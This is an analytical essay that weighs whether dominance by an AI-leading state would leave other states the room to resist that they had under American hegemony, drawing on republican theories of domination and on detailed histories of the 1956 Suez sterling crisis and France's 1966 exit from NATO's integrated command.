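# How states have resisted or escaped a dominant power's leverage, and whether AI dominance would leave the same room

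## The argument that existing dominance is tolerable, and what the cases are meant to test

A hegemon is a state strong enough to set terms for many others that remain formally independent. The United States has held that position across much of the world since 1945. Other governments keep their reserves in dollars, rely on American troops and buy technology they could not easily make at home. American power over them works through leverage, the ability to change another state's conduct by threatening to withhold or impose something that state cares about. Governments have still defied Washington, with mixed results. The best-known cases are Britain over Suez in 1956, France over the command of NATO forces in 1966 and India over its nuclear tests.

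People now cite this history in a dispute over artificial intelligence (AI). Some worry that one country could build an AI lead large and lasting enough to give it leverage over most others, a condition called AI dominance in this report. Others think the worry is overblown because most of the world already lives with a dominant power and gets by.

### The argument and the counter-reply

The case for calm has three steps.

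1. States already live under a hegemon's power.
2. Most of them find this tolerable. They run their own affairs, quarrel with Washington from time to time and seldom try to leave.
3. So AI dominance by a decent state could be tolerable too.

The third step follows from the first two only if we also assume that AI dominance would resemble existing dominance in whatever respect makes existing dominance tolerable. The counter-reply is an objection to that assumption.

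1. The old dominance was tolerable because states could contest it, leave it or outlast it.
2. A decisive lead in AI might take those options away.
3. If it did, the experience of living under American dominance would be a poor guide to living under AI dominance.

The counter-reply is consistent with most states having found American power tolerable. It adds an explanation of why they did, and a forecast. States may instead have tolerated American power because Washington restrained itself, because they gained from the arrangement, or because they had no choice. Historical cases bear directly on the explanation, but they inform the forecast only indirectly, by showing which conditions to look for.

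The forecast also depends on the size of the lead. The largest would come from artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. The United States might race to build it partly on the assumption that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind such a race also make it extremely dangerous, because it would raise the risks of great-power war, of losing control of the systems and of undermining liberal democracy. If they are right about democracy, the decent state in the argument might not stay decent. A smaller lead would presumably leave other states more room, which would weaken the counter-reply.

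Whether the likely leader is decent is also disputable. The newsletter Nonzero considers whether China or the United States would do more damage if a new technology suddenly gave it global hegemony, as judged by an extraterrestrial who has watched the Earth for half a century and has no allegiance to either. Based on compliance with international law, the newsletter doubts that China is the obvious answer. The thought experiment settles little, but it shows that the claim that the leader is decent requires a separate argument.

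### Domination as an unchecked power to interfere

Philosophers in the republican tradition (which is unrelated to the American party) object for a different reason. They understand freedom as having no master, not even a kind one, so they deny that a dominant power's decency is enough to make its dominance tolerable.

Philip Pettit has done the most to develop this view. In 1997 he defined domination as one party having the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that another is in a position to make, even if it never does so. Wood applies this definition to states in *Republican International Relations*. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, still equates freedom with not being subject to another's will, even a benevolent one.

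On Pettit's account, a boss who can fire an employee whenever he likes dominates her even if he is pleasant and has never threatened her, because only his good nature protects her from dismissal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) uses a similar case to show how firing one worker can keep another who saw it obedient, even though the boss has never used his power on her. A hegemon that punishes one ally as a warning could keep the rest obedient in the same way.

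Interference in Pettit's sense covers more than force. It includes removing an option, replacing it with a worse one or misrepresenting it. Economic sanctions mostly replace options with worse ones. A government that could once test a weapon and keep its foreign loans would now lose them if it tested.

The example closest to the argument about hegemony is the colony described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*. An imperial power could govern the colony however it liked but chooses mostly to leave it alone. The colonists revolt and win, and their new government passes more laws than the old one did. If freedom means being left alone, independence made the colonists less free. Republicans take this as a reason to reject that definition. Joseph Priestley made the republican case about the lightly governed American colonies in 1769, arguing that a power that could compel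 them to pay one penny could compel them to pay their last.

Priestley was in effect answering an early version of the tolerability argument. People can find light rule pleasant, and reasonably prefer it to the available alternatives, without being free. Smooth relations are also weak evidence of freedom. The same encyclopedia entry describes a slave who learns to read his master's moods and so is left alone more and more. Republicans accept that his life improves but deny that he becomes freer. Similarly, a government may have excellent relations with Washington because it has learned which policies annoy Washington and quietly avoids them.

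A serious difficulty with all this is that capacities to interfere are everywhere. A gentle giant could overpower his neighbours, and almost any large state could hurt almost any small one. If that is enough for domination, then domination is a permanent feature of social life and hardly worth complaining about. Philosophers call this the problem of "cheap domination", and a defender of the tolerability argument can use it to argue that, since everyone lives under somebody's power, there is no reason to single out this hegemon.

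Republicans and their critics have proposed several revisions. Marilyn Friedman would count only actual or attempted arbitrary interference as domination. Under her rule, a restrained hegemon would not count as dominating anyone, but neither would a kindly slave-owner, and most republicans will not accept that. McCammon instead looks for power suited to coercion, meaning power that can make refusal worse than compliance even when compliance is close to unbearable. His version is easier to apply to states because it replaces a yes-or-no question about capacity with a question about the consequences of refusal.

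### Dependence and the cost of leaving

Frank Lovett, another republican theorist, includes what the weaker party would lose by leaving in his definition of domination. Cotton sets out Lovett's three conditions in *Lovett's Conception of Non-Domination and Its Implications for Distributive Justice*. First, the two parties must be in a social relationship, meaning that one's best choice depends on how the other behaves. Second, the weaker party must depend on the relationship, meaning that it believes it would lose a great deal by leaving. Third, the stronger party's power must be arbitrary, which for Lovett means that no effective rules, procedures or goals known to all concerned constrain it.

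The exit cost is what a party loses by leaving. If the employee is independently wealthy, or could walk into an equally good job tomorrow, her exit cost is close to zero and the boss's whims only irritate her. If he runs the only firm in town, she has to organise her life around them. Lovett thinks domination grows more severe as dependence grows, other things being equal. Lim (2017), in *Domination and the (Instrumental) Case for Free Time*, explains that this is because a stronger party has more leeway to treat a weaker one badly when it knows the weaker one is unlikely to leave.

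Following Lovett, Lim also distinguishes the worse prospects that await someone who leaves from the costs and risks of the move itself. For a state, the worse prospects might be decades without a protector's guarantee, while the costs of the move might be a run on its currency in the week it announces the break, and a government could survive one but not the other.

Pansardi, objecting to Lovett, suggests that the stronger party's power and the weaker party's exit cost may not be separate, because the power may simply consist in controlling something that the weaker party can get nowhere else. If so, a hegemon can lose leverage just because a second supplier appears, without getting any weaker itself.

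Lovett used to require that the two parties have unequal power, but by 2022 he had dropped this requirement in response to Andreas Schmidt's example of two evenly matched gunslingers, either of whom could kill the other at will. If Schmidt is right that they dominate each other, a weaker state that acquires the means to hurt its hegemon has made the domination mutual but has not ended it. Callum Zavos MacRae grants that each gunslinger depends on the other's will but sees no domination, because he thinks the complaint against domination is about unequal status. Wood draws a more drastic conclusion for world politics. He thinks states cannot tenably seek freedom through reciprocal power, in which each has enough strength to hold off the others, and he argues for working towards a global state.

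Pettit and Lovett also disagree about what makes power "arbitrary". *What is arbitrary power?* (2017) distinguishes their readings. For Lovett, arbitrary power is unconstrained power, while for Pettit, in his recent work, it is power that the people subject to it do not control. Pettit's earlier, looser test was whether anything forces the powerful to track those people's interests. The article objects to all three readings, and the choice between them matters for alliances. Suppose a hegemon writes the rules of an alliance by itself, publishes them and reliably follows them. Its power within the alliance is not arbitrary on Lovett's reading, but it is on Pettit's recent one, because the allies have no control over the rules.

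The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on republicanism names only two ways to reduce a master's domination: curb his arbitrary power, or make his subjects less dependent on him. The counter-reply draws on both. A state that can contest a hegemon's decisions has some check on the hegemon's power, and a state that can leave with little loss depends on it less. Outlasting a hegemon is a stranger remedy, because a state remains under its power while waiting for it to decline.

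### Three senses of "reversible"

Much of the talk about whether AI dominance would be reversible runs together three claims.

- The weaker state can leave. An ally pulls its forces out of a joint command and asks foreign troops to go home.
- The hegemon can undo a particular penalty. It lifts its sanctions, and banks start lending again.
- The hegemon can lose its position. Britain lost its own to the United States in the first half of the twentieth century.

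An argument can hold in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose an official defends a ban on selling advanced chips to some country by pointing out that a president could lift it with a signature. The penalty is then reversible, but the country may still be unable to manage without the chips, as it would have to if it left. Being able to lift the ban so easily may even add to the hegemon's leverage, because it can trade the removal for concessions and reimpose the ban later.

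Whether a state can escape a hegemon is also a separate question from whether the hegemon keeps its position. France left NATO's command while the United States remained the leading power in the West, and a hegemon's eventual fall does little for a government that gave in to it forty years earlier. The prediction that an AI lead will feed on itself, with each generation of systems helping to build the next, is about the hegemon's position. It could be right even if that hegemon lifted every sanction it ever imposed. Rost (2026) likewise tests for reversibility separately from non-domination in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, which is about rule by AI systems rather than by states.

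### Four questions for every case

Suez, France, India and the less famous cases differ in almost every detail, so comparing them requires asking the same questions about each.

1. What was the lever? In other words, what did the hegemon withhold or impose, or threaten to?
2. What did the weaker state do?
3. What did it pay, and for how long?
4. What made the outcome possible?

The lever comes first because dominant powers rarely control everything a state needs. A government may be vulnerable over its currency but secure in its territory, or the reverse. States often respond in stages, first refusing, then bargaining, then spending twenty years building whatever they lacked.

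What a state actually lost by leaving is the historical counterpart of Lovett's exit cost, which is what the weaker party expects to lose. The two can differ greatly. A government may stay because it fears a ruin that would never have come, or leave optimistically and suffer the losses later.

The hardest thing to establish is what made the outcome possible, because that requires guessing what would have happened otherwise. The possible explanations are escape routes, the conditions that let a state defy or leave a hegemon. The state may find a rival patron, another strong state willing to supply what the hegemon withholds. It may build a substitute at home. It may also have counter-leverage, something the hegemon needs. These routes are hard to tell apart in practice, since a state with a rival patron often uses the extra time to build a substitute.

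The cases are also a skewed sample. Governments that expected resistance to do them too much harm, and so never tried it, left no crisis for historians to study, so states that thought they had a chance are overrepresented. But the counter-reply makes a causal claim about all the states that lived under American power, including those that never tested it. If states for which leaving would have been disastrous accepted that power as readily as states that could have left with little harm, the possibility of leaving explains less than the counter-reply requires. And if the states that escaped mostly had a rival power as a patron, the chances of escaping AI dominance would depend heavily on whether a country with a decisive lead in AI had any rival able to support them.

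## Suez, 1956: how a run on the pound made Britain withdraw

Britain in 1956 was better placed to defy the United States than almost any other ally. It had its own atomic bomb, a veto in the United Nations (UN) Security Council and a currency that countries around the world used. That autumn it attacked Egypt against American wishes, and within five weeks it agreed to leave. The usual explanation is that the United States refused to rescue the pound until Britain agreed to leave. There is good evidence that this pressure caused the withdrawal, but weaker evidence that it caused the cease-fire a month earlier.

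### From nationalisation to withdrawal

On 26 July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal Company, which was owned mostly by British and French shareholders. In *The Eyes of the World Are Upon You*, Breuss-Burgess traces the decision to a quarrel over the Aswan High Dam. Western governments had withdrawn funding for the dam because they feared Soviet influence in Egypt, and Nasser wanted to use the canal's revenue to pay for it.

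Ministers in London knew that a confrontation might set off a run on the pound. On 6 September Harold Macmillan, the Chancellor of the Exchequer (finance minister), told the cabinet that he would rather have a run than the "slow strangulation" that would follow if Egypt gained control over Arab oil. His most senior official, Sir Edward Bridges, warned that Britain needed the fullest American support. The Spectator (1996) recounts that Macmillan agreed this was the trouble, because the Americans were "being very difficult".

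Later that month Macmillan sounded out his American counterpart, George Humphrey. Humphrey promised nothing, but Macmillan went home confident of American help, according to *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century* (Boughton, 2001). Boughton was the historian of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to member states that are short of foreign currency.

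On 24 October Britain, France and Israel secretly agreed that Israel would invade Egypt and that the other two would then step in, supposedly to protect shipping. Israel attacked on 29 October, and the Anglo-French offensive began two days later. On 2 November the UN General Assembly voted overwhelmingly for an American resolution calling for a cease-fire and a withdrawal. Britain accepted the cease-fire on 6 November.

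Macmillan thought this would satisfy Washington, but the Americans wanted every foreign soldier out of Egypt, and it took them another four weeks to get that commitment. On 3 December the Foreign Secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told Parliament that British and French troops could now leave "without delay". He gave no date in public, although the cabinet had set a deadline of 22 December. Hansard (1956), the official record of Parliament, shows that the opposition's Aneurin Bevan sympathised with Lloyd for having to "sound the bugle of advance to cover his retreat".

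### Why holders of pounds wanted to sell

Britain had kept the pound fixed at $2.80 since 1949. Whenever too many people wanted to sell pounds, the Bank of England held the rate by buying them with its dollar reserves, which it tried to keep at $2 billion or more. According to Boughton, the Bank assumed that traders would take a fall below that level as a sign that Britain might have to devalue the pound or let it float.

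Suppose a merchant in New York sells £1 million at $2.80, for $2.8 million. If Britain then devalues the pound by 10%, to $2.52, he can buy back about £1.11 million, a gain of roughly £111,000. If the peg holds, the most he can lose is about £7,000, because $2.82 was the top of the narrow band that the Bank allowed. Leaving aside interest and dealing costs, he can expect to profit from selling if he thinks the chance of devaluation is above about 6%. Traders call this a one-way bet, because the price can fall a long way but can hardly rise.

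People who were not speculating joined in too. A foreign firm that owed money in pounds could put off buying them, and a British firm that owed dollars could pay early. The Spectator (1956) blamed a great part of the losses on overseas traders and bankers who held no more sterling than they immediately needed, and only some on outright speculation. All of these decisions cost the Bank dollars. That brought the floor nearer and made devaluation more likely, which gave everyone still holding pounds more reason to sell.

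Britain was exposed to a run on the pound because it acted as a banker for other countries. Macmillan told Parliament that sterling financed half the world's trade and payments, so a great many foreigners held pounds and could sell them. Britain's reserves also had to serve the sterling area, a group of mostly Commonwealth countries and colonies that kept their own reserves in pounds. British trade was not the cause, since the country had a surplus on its current account (broadly, its trade and income from abroad) throughout 1956 and 1957.

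The figures below come from Macmillan's statement to Parliament, as recorded in Hansard. The September and October totals are calculated by adding the later losses back to the November total.

| Period in 1956 | Fall in gold and dollar reserves | Reserves at the end |
|---|---|---|
| July to September | $57 million | $2,328 million |
| October | $84 million | $2,244 million |
| November | $279 million | $1,965 million |

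The fall in reserves from July to September would have been larger, at about $230 million, without a one-off receipt from the sale of the Trinidad Oil Company. Time's *Worse to Come* reported that November's loss was the largest for any month in five years and left the reserves at their lowest since December 1952.

The Treasury published the reserves every month, so on 4 December Macmillan would have to announce that they had fallen in November below the minimum Britain had set itself. Boughton argues that unless he could announce a rescue in the same speech, Britain would have had to abandon the $2.80 rate. Humphrey was on holiday until 3 December, and the IMF's new managing director, Per Jacobsson, started work that day, so the British had one day to arrange a rescue.

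### What Washington withheld and then released

Each IMF member has a quota that governs how much it can borrow, and Britain's was $1.3 billion. Britain was virtually entitled to draw a modest part of this, but a large loan depended almost entirely on American support.

On 16 November Macmillan told the American ambassador, Winthrop Aldrich, that he hoped to get $400 million or $500 million from the IMF and to borrow another $600 million against American securities that the British Treasury owned. Aldrich (1956), in *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*, passed this on and asked for instructions. The State Department replied that it was not prepared to go beyond a general telegram it was sending to its embassies.

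Six days later Macmillan himself sent Humphrey a telegram warning that an economic disaster for the free world would be a major victory for the communists (Macmillan, 1956, *Suez and the United States*, reproduced by Britain's National Archives). Humphrey answered that the United States would support Britain when it was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations". Even then, he said, drawing more than $561 million from the IMF would be a problem because it might start a run on the fund.

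President Eisenhower preferred to emphasize the reward. On 13 November, he suggested that American embassies talk to the allies about the help that would follow a satisfactory settlement, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of a Telephone Conversation Between the President and the Acting Secretary* (1956).

The cabinet gave in, and on 3 December Macmillan's representatives asked Humphrey what help Britain would now get. He first repeated his objections to a large loan, then astonished them by proposing that Britain draw $561 million at once and arrange a further $739 million as a stand-by, a line of credit it could use if needed. Together these equaled Britain's entire quota. He wanted a sum so large that nobody would think it worth betting against the pound.

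The next day Macmillan announced the losses and the approach to the IMF together. He could also say that an American government agency would lend against Britain's dollar securities, and that the US Treasury would ask Congress to waive that year's interest, about $82 million, on Britain's post-war loan. The IMF's board approved the package on 10 December, according to Hansard, and only Egypt abstained.

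The IMF made the loan despite its own rules, which forbade lending to cover a "large and sustained" outflow of capital. Boughton says this was essentially what Britain faced. Lord Harcourt, Britain's representative on the board, admitted to Jacobsson that the money would finance such an outflow, and the staff were just as frank in their report to the board. The board approved the loan anyway, because a British failure could have damaged the whole financial system. The IMF also didn't ask for promises about taxes and credit, as a lender might be expected to do. Hansard records Macmillan telling Parliament that the loan was not conditional on any such undertaking.

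This matters for whether American power was arbitrary in Lovett's sense, meaning unconstrained by effective rules. On paper, the IMF's published rule was as much an obstacle to the loan in December as it had been in November. Between those months, Britain had agreed to leave Egypt and Washington had changed its mind.

### Oil

The fighting had also cut off much of Western Europe's oil. The Egyptians sank ships to block the canal, and saboteurs in Syria destroyed three pumping stations on the pipeline from Iraq. An American industry committee had a plan for sending oil across the Atlantic instead, and needed only the US government's permission to start.

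American officials met on 4 November and decided to wait. They saw the handling of oil as one of their best means of changing British and French behaviour, and agreed to "play hard-to-get", according to *Memorandum of a Conversation, Executive Office Building, Washington, November 4, 1956* by MacArthur (1956), the diplomat, not the general.

Four days later Eisenhower's National Security Council heard that Europe would be 10 to 15% short of oil even if every available tanker sailed, and that it had only about two weeks' supply of crude in stock. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 303d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956) shows that Herbert Hoover Jr., the acting secretary of state, wanted to start shipments immediately. Humphrey wanted the plan ready but not in operation until Britain and France complied with the UN. Eisenhower sided mostly with Humphrey,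 and agreed to consider the plan once there was a cease-fire in Egypt and a UN force at work there.

Eisenhower had other reasons besides leverage for withholding oil. Saudi Arabia had just banned oil shipments to Britain and France, and he worried that the Arab states would stop selling to the West if America seemed to be bailing out the invaders. He also thought that promising Britain and France oil would make Egypt less likely to accept a cease-fire. The withheld oil is therefore weaker evidence of coercion than the withheld money, although the officials who met on 4 November plainly saw it as a means of coercion too.

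Withholding oil hurt the Americans as well. On 17 November a State Department official, Dale (1956), urged his superiors to warn the council about the effects of further delay, including on NATO's readiness to withstand an attack. Washington announced its cooperation on 30 November, three days before Lloyd's statement. State Department telegrams show that officials told London in advance because they thought the news might help Lloyd and his French counterpart in their talks that day.

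The shortage also made the currency problem worse, because oil from the United States and Venezuela cost dollars. The government rationed petrol and raised the tax on it by a shilling a gallon.

### Was money decisive?

The case that the run on the pound drove Britain's decisions is weakest for the cease-fire. At the end of October the reserves were still $244 million above the floor, and November's losses had only begun when the cabinet stopped the fighting. Boughton himself attributes the decision to both financial and diplomatic pressure. The General Assembly had voted against Britain. Egypt and Israel had also agreed to stop fighting, which removed the official reason for the intervention. Lloyd told Parliament that Britain stopped for this reason.

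Military defeat explains very little of Britain's decision to withdraw, since Egypt had lost most of its air force and the Anglo-French troops were advancing. But they held only the northern part of the canal, down to Qantara, and the Egyptians had blocked it so thoroughly that capturing the rest would not have reopened it soon. Nasser had pulled his army back into the towns and seemed to be preparing a guerrilla war. Britain could have kept fighting, but the government would not have got what it wanted without sacrifices it was unlikely to accept.

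The financial explanation fits the withdrawal much better. Britain had been under most of the diplomatic pressure for weeks and had used the time to bargain. On 27 November Lloyd and the UN Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, discussed a withdrawal that would take a fortnight. Hammarskjöld's notes, in the National Library of Sweden (1956), show that Lloyd later moved the date of the announcement, dropped the final date for withdrawal and added conditions about passage through the canal. The change by 3 December was that Macmillan had to publish his figures the next day.

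Historians used to attribute Britain's withdrawal entirely to American pressure. Breuss-Burgess reports that since about 2000 they have given more weight to international organisations, and the UN did make it easier for Britain to withdraw. It supplied a force to replace the British and French troops and took over clearing the canal, so Lloyd could claim that the intervention had served its purpose. The US *Department of State Announcement on the Withdrawal of British and French Forces* (1956) also stressed the UN's role. But the UN had no money to lend and could not have set a deadline like the one Macmillan faced.

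Accounts also differ on when the run began. Boughton says the reserves were "merely dripping away" until Israel invaded Egypt, and came under real attack only then. Daily exchange rates, including forward rates (prices agreed now for a later exchange), suggest that traders had stopped believing in the Bank's support for the pound as early as July. eoinaldo's *A War on Two Fronts* dates the start of the attack on sterling to 1955.

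Macmillan's own figures fit parts of both accounts. Excluding the Trinidad sale, the reserves fell by about $77 million a month on average from July to September, close to October's $84 million, so the drain was well under way before the invasion. But November's loss was more than three times October's, and without that jump the reserves would not have fallen below the floor when they did.

If the earlier date is right, Washington withheld help from a country that was already in trouble, rather than causing the trouble itself. A close ally might otherwise have received that help just by asking. Withholding it was still leverage, and it took little effort because the Americans did not have to attack the pound themselves. Humphrey told the National Security Council on 8 November that Britain could "bust itself" into bankruptcy if it did not look out.

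A harder objection is that Britain had other choices. It could have sold its American securities, worth between $750 million and $1 billion, devalued the pound, or let it float. Each choice had serious drawbacks, but none would have left the country destitute. The government wanted to keep the industrial and commercial shares that made up nearly all of its American securities, and a cheaper pound would have raised the price of the oil that Britain had to buy in dollars.

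The cabinet most wanted to protect sterling's role as an international currency. Devaluation would have cut the dollar value of the reserves that other governments kept in London and given them a reason to move their money elsewhere. *Zombie International Currency* (Avaro 2024) shows that Britain used exchange controls, commercial threats and economic sanctions to make sterling-area countries keep their reserves in pounds. Britain therefore gave way to American leverage partly to keep its own leverage over weaker states. The United States would have found it harder to pressure Britain if Britain had cared less about holding other countries' reserves.

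### Why France and Israel were harder to push

France fought alongside Britain without a currency crisis. The franc was not convertible (foreigners could not freely exchange it for dollars), and speculation against it was unimportant. France had also gone to the IMF in time. Humphrey told the council on 8 November that the French had arranged their drawing about three weeks earlier and had already used it up.

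France left Egypt anyway, because it could hardly stay without Britain. A British general, Sir Charles Keightley, commanded the joint force. Hammarskjöld noted that Egypt's foreign minister, Mahmoud Fawzi, had not asked him about France's position, apparently because Fawzi assumed the French would follow Britain's decision.

Israel did not have a convertible currency either, so the Americans looked for another way to apply pressure. According to State Department records from early November, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles suggested an embargo or a tax on all remittances to Israel if it did not comply with the UN. The last Israeli troops left on 12 March 1957, eighty days after the British. The delay is consistent with the financial explanation, but Israel had other reasons for staying, including raids across its border.

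### Egypt's success

Britain failed to defy the United States, but Egypt, a much weaker state, defied Britain and France and got what it wanted. The canal reopened in April 1957 under Egyptian control.

Egypt's army lost badly in Sinai, and little remained of its air force or navy. The energy research group EPRINC (1956) judged that Egypt needed outside aid to recover from the invasion, the closure of the canal and the loss of its reserves. But Egypt also confiscated British and French property worth about $700 million. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 304th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956), by 15 November CIA director Allen Dulles thought Nasser was "much encouraged" and noted that he was trying to set conditions for the UN force.

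Egypt had several escape routes at once. The Soviet Union had sold it arms and backed it in public, which helped restore Nasser's prestige after the defeat in Sinai. Egypt also had counter-leverage, because it could close the canal and other Arab states could withhold their oil. Humphrey complained that the crisis had shown the Arabs what a "singularly strong position" their oil gave them. Above all, the United States wanted the invaders out. Egypt's success is therefore good evidence that a weak state can resist a stronger one when a hegemon shares its aim, but it does little to show that Egypt could have resisted the United States.

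American leverage at Suez served a UN resolution against an invasion, and most of the world had voted for that resolution. Critics who cite Suez against American dominance have to acknowledge this. A republican could welcome the result and still object to the arrangement, because Washington had drafted the resolution, decided what counted as compliance and chose whom to press. Its leverage worked on Britain but not on the Soviet Union, which intervened in Hungary in the same weeks. The US State Department's *The Israeli Invasion of Sinai and the Anglo-French Ultimatum, October 29–30* reports that Dulles compared that intervention with Suez.

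### Britain moves closer to Washington

The Americans easily undid the financial penalty once Britain complied, releasing more money in a day than Macmillan had asked for in November. The political effects lasted longer. Anthony Eden, the prime minister who had ordered the invasion, resigned in January 1957, and Macmillan replaced him.

Many Conservatives were bitter about what the Americans had done, but their leaders mostly wanted to repair relations. *Restoring Special Relationship* describes both Macmillan and his rival for the succession, R. A. Butler, as strong advocates of doing so. It adds that this began to look possible once the troops had left and the US Treasury had agreed, on 21 December, to ease Britain's financial difficulties.

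The largest reward was nuclear cooperation. American law had barred most sharing of nuclear-weapons secrets since 1946, and Britain had built its atomic bomb without American help. In July 1958 the two governments signed a Mutual Defence Agreement that let them exchange weapon designs and let Britain buy a submarine reactor. Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb by then, so it had something to offer in return. In 1962 Britain arranged to buy American Polaris missiles to carry its own warheads.

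After Suez, Britain decided to influence American policy from close by rather than risk another open breach. France drew the opposite lesson and set about depending on Washington less. Staying close got Britain better weapons more cheaply than it could have managed alone, but it also made a later break harder, because a future prime minister who quarrelled with Washington would have to worry about Britain's missiles as well as the pound.

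## France, 1958 to 2009: leaving NATO's command and building a separate deterrent

France is the usual example of an ally that rejected American leadership without being punished for it. In 1966 President Charles de Gaulle withdrew French forces from NATO's command and gave the United States about a year to remove its bases. Washington complied, and France stayed in the alliance. During the same decade France built nuclear weapons despite American efforts to obstruct the program. The United States had less leverage over the bases than over the weapons, because it could hardly stop defending France while it defended West Germany, but it could easily refuse to sell France a computer for the weapons program.

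### The integrated command

Under Article 5 of the 1949 North Atlantic Treaty, each member agrees to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, and to respond as it thinks necessary. Members later created a permanent military organisation with an integrated command, which the treaty itself did not establish. Each government kept its own army but assigned some units to NATO commanders, who made plans for them in peacetime and would direct them in a war. The senior commander in Europe was always an American, and his headquarters was outside Paris.

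De Gaulle disliked this arrangement from the time he returned to power in 1958, two years after Suez had shown how far American aims could differ from French ones. That September he proposed that the United States, Britain and France direct Western strategy together. The proposal failed, and he began to withdraw French forces from NATO's command in stages, starting with the navy.

By March 1966 de Gaulle had little left to withdraw, according to an article from that month republished by the New Statesman (2021). The article called day-to-day integration a myth, useful mainly for radar coverage and early warning. It said the whole navy, most of the army and all but a few air squadrons had been outside American supervision for years. The article was polemical, but the French government gave a similar account, in which the forces still to be removed from NATO's control were the ground and air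 units in Germany.

### What France left and what it kept

In *Letter From President de Gaulle to President Johnson*, sent on 7 March 1966, de Gaulle announced that France would withdraw from NATO's integrated commands, stop placing forces at NATO's disposal and recover full sovereignty over its territory and airspace. He promised that France would remain in the treaty after 1969, when members would first be free to leave it. Unless relations between East and West changed fundamentally, France would also still fight beside any ally that suffered unprovoked aggression.

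France gave the allies its reasons a day later in a memorandum, which *Documents on French withdrawal from NATO* reproduces. The threat to Europe was less immediate than in 1949, and European economies had recovered. International crises now centred on Asia, where many of the allies were not involved. France was acquiring atomic weapons, which by their nature it could not integrate with another country's. The Soviet Union had also ended the American nuclear monopoly. Many in France worried that an American president would not risk American cities to save European ones, though the memorandum was less blunt.

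France would discuss only the practical arrangements, not the principle. It explained in the memorandum that talks on the principle would fail, because the other members wanted to keep the organisation as it was or strengthen it.

| Arrangement | Before 1966 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| North Atlantic Treaty | France was a member | France was still a member |
| Supreme command in Europe and the Central Europe command | French officers took part, and France hosted both headquarters | France left, and both headquarters moved abroad |
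| French ground and air forces in Germany | France assigned them to NATO | They stayed in Germany under French command |
| American bases and depots in France | American officers ran them | The Americans left |
| American fuel pipeline across France | The Americans used it | The Americans went on using it |

Johnson replied at length on 22 March. He was "puzzled" that de Gaulle thought allied troops impaired French sovereignty, since France had invited them. He had always considered their presence a wise exercise of that sovereignty. He also doubted that a promise to fight was enough without a command structure, plans and forces ready beforehand. Relying on separate national forces in a crisis, he wrote, had "proved disastrous in the past". He ended by saying France could resume its place whenever it decided to return.

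Johnson and de Gaulle disagreed about whether an arrangement that a country freely accepts can make it less free, a question that also divides republican philosophers. Johnson thought it could not. De Gaulle objected to foreign authority on French soil even though France had consented to it and the Americans had used it considerately.

### Moving out

On 29 March France proposed that American forces leave by 1 April 1967. Washington objected and asked for two years, but de Gaulle refused in late April, according to The Press' *Formally Rejected* (1966). Johnson then ordered the military to meet the French deadline. GAO's *Movement Of American Forces From France (Operation FRELOC)* (1968) found that the army and air force had moved out by 31 March 1967.

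About 70,000 people had to leave, including 38,000 dependents of soldiers and civilian staff. They left behind about 190 installations and moved or disposed of more than 800,000 tons of supplies. Time reported that NATO's military headquarters would move to a village in southern Belgium and its civilian headquarters to prefabricated buildings near Brussels airport. The move was rushed, and according to GAO, a computer program error caused the army to lose track of stocks worth $107 million. Officials expected to need five years to find the last $75 million worth.

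The two governments then argued about the bill for almost eight years. The Senate Finance Committee's *Settlement for "FRELOC" Debt* (1975) records the American case. Four bilateral agreements allowed the bases to stay for as long as the treaty was in force, unless both governments agreed otherwise. One of them also allowed either side to end it two years after asking for a revision. Washington had offered to apply that two-year rule to all the bases, but France had refused.

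In January 1969 the United States claimed $378 million, with $276 million for the lost use of its facilities and $102 million for moving. It assumed that an installation lasted 20 years from the date when half the money for it had been spent. For an installation that reached that point in 1954, eight years remained in 1966, so the United States claimed 40% of the original cost, adjusted for higher building costs.

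French officials would not discuss the claim seriously until October 1972. They first offered about $43 million and eventually agreed to pay $100 million in instalments, roughly a quarter of what Washington had asked for. American officials told the senators that they had no way to make France pay even that much. In May 1966 France had stopped accepting the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction over disputes about national defence.

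The United States recovered some of the cost in other ways. The other allies reimbursed it up to $96 million in return for a share of whatever France paid, and the Pentagon used the move to cut 18,000 military posts. France therefore paid little directly for leaving, and the allies that stayed bore part of the cost.

### Why Washington did not retaliate

American officials had considered their response before de Gaulle's letter arrived. Early in 1966 Secretary of State Dean Rusk sent American missions to NATO countries advice from Douglas Dillon, a former ambassador to France and Treasury secretary. According to the U.S. State Department's *Circular Telegram From the Department of State to All NATO Missions*, Dillon advised avoiding reprisals "no matter what the temptation". He thought they would not work and would irritate de Gaulle and rally French people to his side.

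If de Gaulle asked American troops to leave, Dillon wanted Washington to agree gracefully. He opposed offering France a bilateral defence agreement in place of NATO, because other members might want one too and France would then find it harder to return. He also opposed substantial concessions, since he expected de Gaulle's successor to be friendlier. Until then, he thought the United States should make it clear to the French public that there was "an empty chair always ready and waiting".

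Johnson mostly followed this line, though not always graciously. Sun Journal recounts that he told his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that when a man asks you to leave his house, "you get your hat and go". He also restrained advisers who wanted a harsher response. But according to Rusk's recollections in Prospect, Johnson insisted that Rusk ask de Gaulle whether the Americans should take their war cemeteries with them.

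Restraint also suited the United States because it had few good ways to punish France. The obvious threat was to stop defending France, but American troops in West Germany would have to resist a Soviet attack before it reached France. To make the threat credible, the United States would have had to put West Germany at risk as well. Harry Byrd, who chaired the 1975 Senate hearing, complained that France had continued to enjoy the alliance's protection after expelling its forces.

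Financial pressure was not promising either because, unlike Britain during Suez, France in 1966 did not urgently need dollars. The United States was worried about its own reserves, and GAO found that concern about gold leaving the country had helped delay the choice of new bases.

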